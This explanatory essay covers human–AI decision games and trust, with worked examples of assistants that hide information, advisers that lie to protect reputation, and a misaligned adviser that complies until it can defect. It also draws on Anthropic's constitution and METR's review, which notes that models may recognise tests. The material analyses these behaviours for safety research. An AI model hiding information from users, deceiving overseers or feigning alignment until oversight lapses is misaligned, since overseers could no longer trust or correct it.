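Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. When it asks, the operator infers that the shelf is unsafe and stops the grab. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she would mind the damage, but this arrangement still raises the expected payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. The robot's decision to ask also no longer depends on how common she thinks hazards are. Without the shared understanding, she would intervene only if she put the chance of a hazard above about 34%.

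Tong's robot can only proceed or ask. If it could also cancel the grab, as Garber's assistant can, it might avoid the accident without the operator's help. The operator can also learn from experience. A grab from the faulty shelf topples the stack or drops an item 90% of the time, and a grab from a sound shelf never does, so one accident is usually enough to convince her. The robot could instead ask whenever it finds a hazard, so that she learns what its questions mean. But if that takes her a round, she still approves the first dangerous grab.

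### A few words can reduce deference

If the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, it can always defer to her without loss, because its observations add nothing to what she knows. The human could equally tell the assistant everything she has seen and let it decide. Partial communication can make the assistant defer less than it would with no communication.

In an example adapted from Garber and colleagues, the assistant sees whether a program is of type X, Y or Z, and the user sees which of four systems she has. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

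| | Program X | Program Y | Program Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| System 2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| System 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| System 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With no messages, the assistant should always wait. The user then approves only on system 4, and the expected payoff is 30/12, compared with 29/12 for running program Z without asking.

Suppose the assistant can now send one of two messages before it acts or waits. Confusing X with Y greatly lowers the payoff, so it should use one message for each, which leaves none for Z. If it also uses Y's message for Z and always waits, the expected payoff is 38/12. If it instead runs Z without asking, the expected payoff is 39/12, so it stops deferring about Z. With a third message, it could identify every program, always defer, and reach 43/12.

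Each extra message raises the payoff, but the assistant's deference first falls and then recovers as messages are added. Garber and colleagues show that one extra message can turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does. They also find that letting the *human* send fewer messages may make the assistant defer less.

An adviser whose patient understands only some of what it says is in the same position as the assistant with two messages. It may explain the choices where a mistake would be most serious and make the others itself.

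### Why an assistant might hide things

An assistant that acts alone doesn't change what information the human has. Emmons and colleagues asked whether an assistant that perfectly shares her goals would ever reduce that information. They say an action interferes with her observations if another available action would have the same effects on the world and give her a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the facts.

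The assistant often has no reason to interfere. Suppose it is installing software on a remote computer where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user must then decide whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected payoff of −0.5, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success, and her expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.5. An assistant that shares her goals will therefore turn logging on, even though the log will show her when it has failed. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with systems trained on human ratings, which can gain from hiding error messages.

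The assistant may interfere, however, if it knows something it can't tell her any other way. Suppose the user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Only some work with her other software, and the assistant knows which. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best plan is to remove every version that won't work, so that she succeeds whichever one she picks. If only one of four versions worked, a random choice from the full list would succeed 25% of the time.

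This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if telling the user everything it knows takes no time or effort. Emmons and colleagues doubt the second condition often holds in practice, because communication takes both, and the assistant and user may not understand each other.

The assistant may also hide information to learn what the user wants. Suppose the user must choose one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer has a graphics processor, and slightly about which company made its ordinary processor. The assistant knows neither preference. Today both computers have only ordinary processors, but later the assistant will have to choose for her between a computer with a graphics processor and one without. Getting her favourite maker today is worth 1, and getting the right kind of computer later is worth 10.

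If the assistant describes today's computers truthfully, she picks her favourite maker, and the assistant has to guess about the later choice. The expected payoff is 1 + 5 = 6. If the assistant makes one of the computers appear to have a graphics processor, her choice reveals which kind she prefers. She gets her favourite maker only half the time, but the later choice is certain to be right, so the expected payoff is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

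The user could make this trick unnecessary by using her choice as a code, such as picking the first computer if she prefers graphics processors. But she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand, and she would have to ignore her preference between the makers. Letting her state her preference would be simpler. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both parties can communicate fully, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere and the human takes what she sees at face value. A channel from the assistant to the user is not enough here, because the assistant lacks information that the user has.

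Finally, the assistant may hide information from a user who makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two options, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. She is noisily rational, so she makes more mistakes when the options seem closer in value.

With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the better option is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. Her expected payoff is 3.86. With the summary, she expects the better option to be worth 4 in either case and chooses it 98% of the time, for an expected payoff of 3.93. This calculation doesn't include the length of the manual. The summary helps because she doesn't find out when little is at stake, so she makes fewer mistakes in those cases.

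A user who never makes mistakes would get 4 from either document, so the assistant has no incentive to withhold details from her. The incentive also disappears for a user with twice as much noise in her choices, who gets 3.71 from the manual and 3.52 from the summary. She makes so many mistakes that, to choose reliably, she needs to know when the stakes are high. An assistant that withheld details from everyone who seemed error-prone would therefore harm some of the people it meant to help.

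### Hiding more as the gap grows

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two scores, each between 0 and 1. The user sees one score for every product, and the assistant sees the other score for some of them. The assistant can only hide products from the user, and hiding a product also hides her score for it.

When the assistant had no private information, hiding products always lowered the payoff. As the assistant learned more of the scores, the best number of products to hide increased. But hiding too many lowered the payoff if the user chose well, because she could no longer use what she knew.

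For a user who chose almost at random, the assistant's best plan was to hide four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for her. This was true even when the assistant saw only two scores and she saw five. A user who chose completely at random would get 1 on average with all the products visible, and about 1.21 if the assistant showed only the one it thought best.

These simulations rest on a simple model of human error that Emmons and colleagues did not test on people. They do suggest that an assistant would interfere more as it gained private information, if hiding things were its only way to communicate. An assistant that could say "choose the third one" would not need to hide anything to get its message across.

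### How this fits with the theorem about information

An optimal assistant can destroy information, even though information cannot lower the best payoff available in a common-payoff game. Emmons and colleagues explain this apparent conflict by distinguishing a single action from the rule that produces it.

In the software list example, a user who doesn't know why an entry is missing learns less from the shortened list than from the full one. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work, she can infer from the shortened list that every version on it will. She no longer learns which unsuitable versions are available, so each list gives her information that the other doesn't. Removing an entry interferes with her observations when viewed as a single action, but the assistant's rule as a whole does not.

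The earlier result that some optimal policy pair leaves the human's information intact uses this broader sense of interference. Its proof starts from an optimal rule that does interfere. The assistant can switch to a more informative rule with the same effects on the world, and the human can add the missing noise herself, so she acts exactly as before and the payoff is no lower. The rest of the proof shows that these improvements eventually stop, because at least one optimal rule leaves her as certain as possible about the state of the world.

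The broader definition also counts some failures to act as interference. If an assistant knows that a door is locked and doesn't try the handle, it withholds information it could have shown the user without any downside.

This explanation covers the software list but not the other two kinds of interference. Disguising a computer and replacing the manual with a summary both leave the user less informed even if she knows the assistant's rule. Neither contradicts the theorem, which concerns the best joint plan. In these cases the user doesn't follow her part of that plan, because she either chooses only for immediate benefit or makes mistakes.

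Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's rule can still form accurate probabilities, even if she is less certain than she could have been. But the user with the shortened list can choose well without knowing the rule, and if she doesn't know it, she may wrongly believe that the missing versions aren't available. If she later finds one, she will be no more able to tell why the assistant hid it than the patient who discovers a hidden scan.

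### What the models assume

Garber and colleagues assume that both parties know the structure of the game, including the payoffs and how likely each situation is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for a human who makes mistakes, but still assumes that both parties know all the parameters. Real users rarely know what their assistant can see, let alone when it will choose to ask.

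Garber and colleagues also assume that asking for feedback does not reduce the payoff. In the first file example, the optimal assistant asks half the time. If each question reduced the payoff by 2.5 or more, the assistant would do at least as well by never asking.

Garber and colleagues prove that even in these simple games, deciding whether any joint plan reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so finding the best plan is hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn a nearly optimal plan over repeated rounds. The human changes behaviour only occasionally, while the assistant adapts quickly. But only the human has private information in that model, so the methods don't cover an assistant that knows things its user doesn't.

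All these games give the two parties a common payoff, and Garber and colleagues warn that it may not capture everything the human cares about. The user in the file example may want the final say over what runs on her computer, and the payoffs in the table don't include that. The gain of 0.75 from acting without asking could then be a loss by her own standards.

A third party can also undo the benefit of a well-informed assistant. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) shows that an informed AI can leave a player worse off even if it shares that player's objective, because an opponent who knows about the AI changes strategy. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover anyone with an adviser that can predict illness, since only people who expected to claim would buy a policy. A patient could then lose access to insurance before the adviser had told them anything.

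## How the weaker party can tell whether goals are shared

The optimistic result also assumed that both agents are certain they share goals. A real patient can't be certain of this, so they may have good reason to refuse advice even from an adviser who wants exactly what they want.

### One piece of advice that looks wrong

Call an adviser aligned if it shares the patient's goals and misaligned if it doesn't. Suppose the patient is 90% sure that the adviser is aligned. Some good advice looks wrong to a person who knows no medicine, so an aligned adviser's recommendations look wrong 5% of the time. A misaligned adviser's look wrong 20% of the time. If today's recommendation looks wrong, the patient's confidence should fall to

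$$\frac{0.9\times 0.05}{0.9\times 0.05+0.1\times 0.20}\approx 69\%.$$

Suppose also that following an aligned adviser is worth 1, following a misaligned one is worth −3, and refusing is worth 0. If $p$ is the patient's confidence that the adviser is aligned, the expected value of following the advice is $p-3(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%. Following the advice was worth 0.6 at 90% confidence but is worth about −0.23 at about 69%, so the patient refuses.

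The patient has made no mistake, even though 69% of such refusals reject good advice from an aligned adviser. The adviser can't help by insisting, because a misaligned adviser would insist too.

Two recommendations that look right would bring the patient's confidence back up to 76%. But this works only if the patient can judge a recommendation on hearing it. A patient who judges advice by its results learns nothing from advice they don't follow, so one refusal can end the relationship.

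### What a wider gap does to the evidence

As the gap between the adviser's medical ability and the patient's understanding grows, more of the adviser's good advice looks wrong to the patient. A misaligned adviser that can predict the patient's reactions can also avoid advice that would arouse suspicion. The table shows the effect on a patient who knows how often each kind of adviser's recommendations look wrong and starts out 90% confident that the adviser shares their goals.

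| Aligned advice looks wrong | Misaligned advice looks wrong | Confidence after one wrong-looking recommendation | Average number of recommendations for an aligned adviser to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 69% | about 26 |
| 15% | 20% | 87% | about 290 |
| 15% | 15% | 90% | never |

In the second row, one odd recommendation no longer makes the patient refuse, so in that respect a wider gap produces less conflict. But good conduct is also weaker evidence, so a patient who began at 60% would need twelve right-looking recommendations in a row to reach 75%, compared with five in the first row. In the last row, the patient's first opinion never changes, so a trusting patient will follow an impostor and a suspicious one will keep refusing an aligned adviser.

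The patient may also fail to notice that the gap has widened. Suppose an aligned adviser's recommendations now look wrong 15% of the time, but the patient still expects 5% from an aligned adviser and 20% from a misaligned one. The evidence will then count against the adviser on average, and after enough recommendations the patient will become almost certain that the adviser is misaligned.

An impostor can also behave perfectly until a decision is worth being exposed for. If the harm from following bad advice on that decision would be 99 times the benefit from following good advice, the patient needs to be at least 99% sure the adviser is not an impostor. A spotless record leaves the patient only 90% sure, because an impostor waiting for that decision would have one too.

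### An honest adviser who lies

An adviser who knows that the decision maker doubts her motives may change her advice because of it. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) studied an adviser who has the same preferences as the decision maker but might be mistaken for one with a known bias. His main example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is bad, even though she cares only about good policy and doesn't value her reputation for its own sake.

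In a medical version, the patient worries that the adviser is biased towards aggressive treatment. Aggressive treatment is right half the time, and the adviser's private finding is correct 75% of the time. The patient chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1. The right level is either 0 or 1, and the loss is the squared distance from it. The patient then learns which level was right, and the two face a second decision of the same kind.

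Suppose the patient is initially 90% sure that the adviser is unbiased, and that a biased adviser always recommends aggressive treatment. A recommendation of caution then proves that the adviser is unbiased. If the adviser recommends aggressive treatment and that advice is wrong, the patient's confidence falls to 69%. Even if that advice is right, confidence falls to 87%, because biased advisers give it more often than unbiased ones.

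An unbiased adviser who finds that aggressive treatment is best can therefore gain influence over the second decision by lying about the first. With these numbers, lying is worthwhile only if the second decision is more than about 84 times as important as the first. For a patient who starts at 50%, the threshold is about 12 times, so the adviser has more reason to lie when the patient is more doubtful.

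Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, the first piece of advice conveys no information. As unbiased advisers recommend caution more often, a recommendation of aggressive treatment becomes more suspicious. Biased advisers then have less reason to make it, so recommending caution stops being a sign of good faith. The patient ends up ignoring either recommendation. The damage is limited because this happens only when the current decision is relatively unimportant.

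Greater accuracy can solve the problem. If an adviser's findings are always correct, a patient who later learns the facts can treat any advice they contradict as proof of bias. Such an adviser can therefore tell the truth about the first decision if it cares enough about the second. An adviser can also be honest if it can prove afterwards what it had found. The problem is worst when the adviser relies on expert judgement that it can't put into a form the patient could check, which is also the hardest kind of knowledge to explain.

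The patient wouldn't necessarily do better by promising to ignore the adviser's record. Morris points out that concern for reputation also makes biased advisers behave better and helps the decision maker identify them. He adds that an unbiased adviser who likes telling the truth for its own sake is easier to distinguish from a biased one. The patient would be safer with such an adviser, even though their goals would no longer match exactly, since the adviser would value honesty apart from recovery.

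### A mechanic nobody hires

Doubt can also end a relationship before the expert gives any advice. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a mechanic who serves a series of motorists and whose wish to look good destroys everything both sides could have gained. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what the motorist wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic did but not whether the cars needed them.

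Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong one is worth −3, and each need is equally likely. A bad mechanic is then worth −1 on average, so a motorist who expected a good mechanic to be honest would hire one only if more than 50% sure that he was good. If motorists start out 90% sure of a mechanic, their confidence falls to 82% after he replaces one engine, 69% after two and 53% after three, even if he was right each time. A fourth replacement would lower it to 36%, and nobody would hire him again.

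Suppose a good mechanic at 53% finds a car that needs a new engine. If he does a tune-up instead, he proves he is good, because a bad mechanic never does one. The wrong repair leaves him 4 worse off than the right one, but he makes this up if he expects more than four further customers. A motorist who foresees this won't hire him, since a mechanic who always does tune-ups is also worth −1 to the motorist on average.

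So nobody hires a mechanic at 53%. A mechanic at 69% would then lose all his business by replacing one more engine, so he has the same reason to do a needless tune-up, and motorists avoid him too. The same reasoning applies at 82% and then at 90%, so the mechanic never gets a first customer.

Ely and Välimäki also show that the parties can avoid such losses when they all have long-run objectives. A motorist with one car bears the whole risk of trying a mechanic, while later motorists get most of the benefit from what the trial reveals. A patient who will consult the same adviser for years can accept some risk at first because he or she will benefit later from what it reveals.

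Forgetting the past is a poor remedy. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, if motorists see only a fixed number of recent periods, collapse still occurs when that number is large. A small number prevents collapse, but only because motorists never learn enough to change their decisions.

### Recommending what looks good

In the next model, the patient knows exactly what the adviser wants, and the two disagree about only one thing. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, consider an adviser who agrees with the decision maker about the value of every project but gets nothing if the decision maker rejects them all. (The earlier adviser who differed from the patient only in priors distorted its advice by hiding findings. This one distorts its ranking of the options.)

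Suppose the projects are two treatments. The first is worth either 1 or 7, the second either 4 or 6, and all four combinations are equally likely. Only the adviser knows the values. Refusing both treatments is worth 5.2 to the patient and 0 to the adviser.

If the adviser always named the better treatment, recommending the first would mean it was worth 7. Recommending the second would mean it was worth 5 on average, so the patient would refuse it. The second treatment has the higher average value overall, but the first looks better once the adviser recommends it.

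In equilibrium the adviser leans towards recommending the first treatment. When the first is worth 1 and the second 4, it recommends the first a third of the time, although both parties would prefer the second. This makes its recommendations of the second treatment more believable, because it makes fewer of them when that treatment is worth only 4. The patient always accepts a recommendation of the first treatment, and accepts a recommendation of the second a quarter of the time.

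The patient's expected payoff is 5.75. If refusing treatment were worth only 4.9, the patient would accept every recommendation, the adviser would be honest, and the payoff would be 6. So having a better alternative to treatment leaves the patient worse off. The patient would also get 6 by letting the adviser decide, and Che and colleagues prove that full delegation is better than advice whenever the advice is distorted in this way.

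But the patient has to be fairly sure what the adviser wants before giving up the veto. An adviser who always chose the worse treatment would be worth 3 on average. Letting the adviser decide would then be better than refusing treatment only if the patient were more than 73% sure that the adviser wasn't of that kind.

### Partners who would rather not find out

*Engineering Commonality* (Tirole, 2025) shows why two parties who are unsure whether they agree may prefer to stop investigating early. In the paper, two team members work harder the more they believe their interests coincide. Each one's effort makes the other's more productive and may benefit the other directly. Before starting work, they can run a series of tests to see how far they agree.

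As a simplified example, suppose two partners will each work on a project only if they are at least 75% sure that they agree. The project is worth 1 to each if both work, even if they later turn out to disagree, and 0 otherwise. They start out 60% sure, and each test either exposes a disagreement or slightly raises their confidence. The project goes ahead 80% of the time if they stop testing at 75%, but only 60% of the time if they test until they are certain. Tirole finds that the best plan is generally to test up to some level of confidence and then stop.

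For a patient who is 90% confident that the adviser shares their goals, following the advice is worth 0.6, and a free test that revealed the adviser's goals with certainty would raise this to 0.9. Tirole's partners, by contrast, avoid such a test because each depends on the other's effort, which doubt would reduce. His result therefore applies better to a long course of rehabilitation, where patient and adviser must both keep working, than to a single decision about surgery.

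Partners may also disagree about how much to find out. If they can prove what they say about themselves, Tirole finds that the one who wants to know more prevails, because the other's silence would be revealing. If they can't, the more reluctant partner can keep the other from learning more by always giving the answer that suggests agreement. So a patient who only asks the adviser about its values may learn nothing.

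### What Anthropic asks of Claude

AI developers face a version of the patient's problem with the models they train. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and conduct the company wants from Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that the document's first priority is for Claude to be "broadly safe", so that humans can oversee AI during this stage of its development.

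Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI that people can rightly trust on the evidence they have. Anthropic accepts that Claude might be confident that its values are good, and might be right, and that people with all of Claude's evidence might agree. But people don't have that evidence, so Claude should not deceive its overseers or resist correction, even when it is convinced that doing so would turn out well. It may still disagree openly and decline to take part in things it thinks are wrong.

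In the medical example, this means an adviser who is certain of its own goals should still act on the patient's 69%. Such a rule also helps patients detect misaligned advisers, because if aligned advisers never override patients, any adviser that does must be misaligned. If aligned advisers sometimes override patients for good reasons, an override is much weaker evidence of misalignment. Even with the rule, a misaligned adviser that is willing to wait can avoid detection by complying until it no longer needs to.

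Publishing the rule doesn't show that Claude follows it, and Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. Anthropic says in its announcement of the constitution that it uses the text at several stages of training and that Claude uses it to produce training data. A model that had learned the text without acquiring the values would probably describe its values in the same words, so Claude's agreement with the constitution is weak evidence that the training worked.

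### How much outsiders can rule out

Better evidence has to come from tests and from people who can inspect the system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that appeared across many settings without anyone noticing. It drew on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, and tests of the models themselves. It also listed reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

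METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

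This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but is little evidence about much more capable ones, because the main reason for thinking the risk is low disappears as capabilities grow. Passing a test is also weak evidence if a misaligned model would usually pass it. For example, if every aligned model passes and 80% of misaligned ones do, a pass raises confidence that a model is aligned from 90% to only about 92%.

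Outsiders also depend on what the company lets them see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anyone who reads only the published version has to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't examine.

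### If the model is right

An obvious objection to Anthropic's position is that it gives up benefits whenever the model has good values. The aligned adviser in the medical example knows that the operation would help, and a patient who refuses it may die. Anthropic accepts in the constitution that its approach leads to losses of this kind and that they may not be small.

People can't choose a rule that applies only to aligned models. A rule that lets an adviser override a refusal whenever it is confident would also let a confident misaligned adviser do so. Given the evidence available to a patient at 69%, such a rule loses 0.23 each time on average, which is why the patient refused. An aligned adviser has some reason to accept this too, because faulty training could have left it with the wrong goals and the same confidence in them.

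Refusing also leaves time to gather better evidence. Suppose the patient faces 100 similar decisions and stays 69% confident that the adviser is aligned. The expected payoff is about −23 for following the adviser every time and 0 for refusing every time. It rises to about 62 if the patient refuses the first ten while researchers establish for certain whether the adviser is aligned, then follows the other 90 if it is.

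The reply depends on such research being possible. If nobody finds a way to raise the patient's confidence above 75%, the patient will refuse all 100 recommendations, and in 69% of cases that means refusing an aligned adviser every time.

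## Combining judgements of unequal quality

Even if the patient no longer doubts the adviser's goals, and the two only have to judge whether an operation would help, their joint decision can be worse than the adviser's alone. In the earlier example, where an operation went ahead only if both voted for it, honest voting cut the chance of a correct decision from 90% to 75%. Psychologists have measured this kind of loss in pairs of people, and newer studies have measured it in people working with AI.

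### Two people looking for a faint signal

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, gave pairs of people a visual task. They saw two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Both showed six striped patches in a ring, but in one display a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained the odd patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer, and then learned whether it was right.

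The researchers measured the sensitivity of each person's decisions and of the pair's joint decisions, meaning how quickly accuracy improved as the odd patch became clearer. In the first experiment, with 15 pairs, the weaker partner was always more than half as sensitive as the stronger one, and the joint decisions were significantly better than the stronger partner's own.

In the second experiment, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display, both displays, or neither, at random on each trial. The pairs still gained from talking when their displays were equally clear or equally noisy. When only one display was noisy, they did no better on average than the partner with the clearer view. If the weaker partner had less than about 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than the stronger partner alone.

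Two further experiments showed that the gain came from talking. Fourteen pairs who could see each other's choices but not discuss them did no better than their stronger member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Eleven pairs who could talk but never learned the right answers still gained.

### Where the loss comes from

Bahrami and colleagues explain these results with a model in which the partners share only their confidence. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in contrast, positive if the odd patch is in the second display. Partner $i$ perceives $x_i$, which is $\Delta$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The partner's sensitivity is $s_i = 1/\sigma_i$, and their confidence is $z_i = x_i/\sigma_i$. The partners add their confidences and choose the second display if the total is positive.

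Each $z_i$ has mean $s_i\Delta$ and variance 1, so the total has mean $(s_1+s_2)\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$. Dividing the first by the second gives the pair's sensitivity:

$$s_{\text{confidence}} = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

If partner 1 is the stronger, this is higher than $s_1$ only when $s_2/s_1 > \sqrt2 - 1$, or about 41%.

Partners who could share what they saw and how reliable it was as two separate facts would do better. They would weight each perception by $1/\sigma_i^2$, which is the same as adding $s_1z_1 + s_2z_2$. This total has mean $(s_1^2+s_2^2)\Delta$ and variance $s_1^2+s_2^2$, so

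$$s_{\text{full}} = \sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2},$$

which is never lower than $s_1$.

The table applies both formulas to a stronger partner with a sensitivity of 1. The percentages are for a patch that this partner, working alone, would judge correctly 84% of the time.

| Weaker partner's sensitivity | Weaker partner alone | Pair sharing only confidence | Pair sharing signal and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
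| 0.6 | 73% | 1.13 (87%) | 1.17 (88%) |
| 0.3 | 62% | 0.92 (82%) | 1.04 (85%) |

In the second row, the same weaker partner can lower or raise the pair's accuracy, depending on how the two combine their judgements. The gap in sensitivity therefore doesn't cause the loss by itself. Confidence from someone with a poor view is more often due to noise, but the simple sum gives it full weight. The loss would disappear if both partners scaled down their confidence to match their own reliability before speaking.

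A wider capability gap makes correct weighting more important, even though the pair gains less from combining judgements. If the stronger partner's sensitivity is 1 and the weaker partner's is 0.1, the pair can reach a joint sensitivity of at most 1.005. If the weaker partner sees nothing but still reports confidence in the usual way, adding the two reports without weighting them lowers the pair's sensitivity to 0.71.

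The results matched the confidence formula in every condition, while the full-sharing formula predicted more success than partners achieved when only one display was noisy. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that partners may have shared both facts and used them badly.

### The same limit without words

In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021) repeated the task with partners who could communicate only by touch. When partners disagreed, their handles became linked so that each could feel the other's force as they moved a shared cursor left or right. Of the 17 pairs analysed, those with a sensitivity ratio above 0.4 did better than their stronger member and those below it did worse, as the confidence formula predicts. Partners settled each disagreement in about 3 seconds, compared with 14 for pairs who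 talked. Whoever moved first got their way about two thirds of the time.

How partners communicate can still matter. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012), one partner had the noisy display throughout, so the difference in accuracy was easy to notice. Even so, the fifteen pairs who talked did significantly worse than their better member. Another fifteen pairs marked their confidence on a five-step scale without talking, and did no worse than their better member. But when both partners had equally clear displays, talking worked well, and the scale alone gave no clear gain. The researchers suggest that people who talk tend to assume their partner is about as reliable as they are.

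### Why the better partner gives way

Mahmoodi and colleagues measured this tendency directly in *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015). They put 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China into pairs, and each pair did a similar visual task 256 times. Both partners stated a choice and how confident they were. If they disagreed, one of them, picked at random, made the final decision. In these disagreements, the more competent partner was right about 70% of the time but gave way more than 40% of the time, while the less competent partner, who was right about 30% of the time, gave way only about half the time.

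According to the university's account, the better partner should give way in 30% of disagreements and the weaker partner in 70%. This is correct only if the partners can tell from each other's confidence which disagreements the weaker one has got right. A better partner who can't tell should never give way, and the pair would then be right in 70% of disagreements. If the better partner gave way at random in 30% of disagreements, this would fall to 58%, and at a rate of 40% it would fall to 54%.

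This equality bias persisted when the researchers showed both partners how well each was doing, and when they paid for correct decisions. The partners shared a goal and had good evidence of the gap, but still gave the weaker one too much say. The researchers suggest that people may not want sole responsibility for a joint decision, or may want to feel included in it. The review *Making better decisions in groups* adds that group members tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to see.

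Whether partners decide privately before they negotiate also seems to matter. *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* compared pairs who first decided privately with pairs who negotiated from the start. The first group gave the less reliable partner's judgement too much weight. In the second, the more reliable partner dominated and joint decisions improved, even when the researchers had secretly degraded one partner's display.

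### People working with AI

A person advised by a capable AI may have these social habits even if the AI does not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

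When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

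These losses came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. In tasks such as writing or making images, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but with only 34 results the gain could have been due to chance. The effects also varied widely between experiments, and the AI systems were much weaker than today's.

### When doctors overrule the machine

Later medical studies show the same pattern. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

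| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Clinicians right when overruling the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

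The last column largely explains the others. If clinicians keep any answer on which they and the AI agree, their final answers differ from the AI's only where they overrule it. The pair then beats the AI exactly when the clinicians are right in more than half of those cases. Campagner and colleagues prove this, along with a matching condition for beating the clinicians. (In the X-ray study, clinicians sometimes abandoned an answer on which both had agreed, but their gains elsewhere outweighed the resulting errors.)

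Campagner and colleagues call the first four results a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest that the clinicians resisted the AI too often, much like the less competent partners in the study of equality bias. In the study of gut bleeding, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% of the time, so they didn't easily give up good judgements. They also kept 63% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. The other three studies look similar.

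All four studies used a simulated AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a real one called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites sources for its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

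With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. As a group, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. But the published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored about 5 points higher if they had copied its answer every time.

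The physicians relied heavily on the sources. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without a source supporting CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases with one.

In the disagreements where the physician saw no supporting source and one of the two was right, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25. By the same counts, the simple rule of following CORA only when a source supports its answer would have given an accuracy of 84.1%, which is better than the physicians managed but worse than CORA alone.

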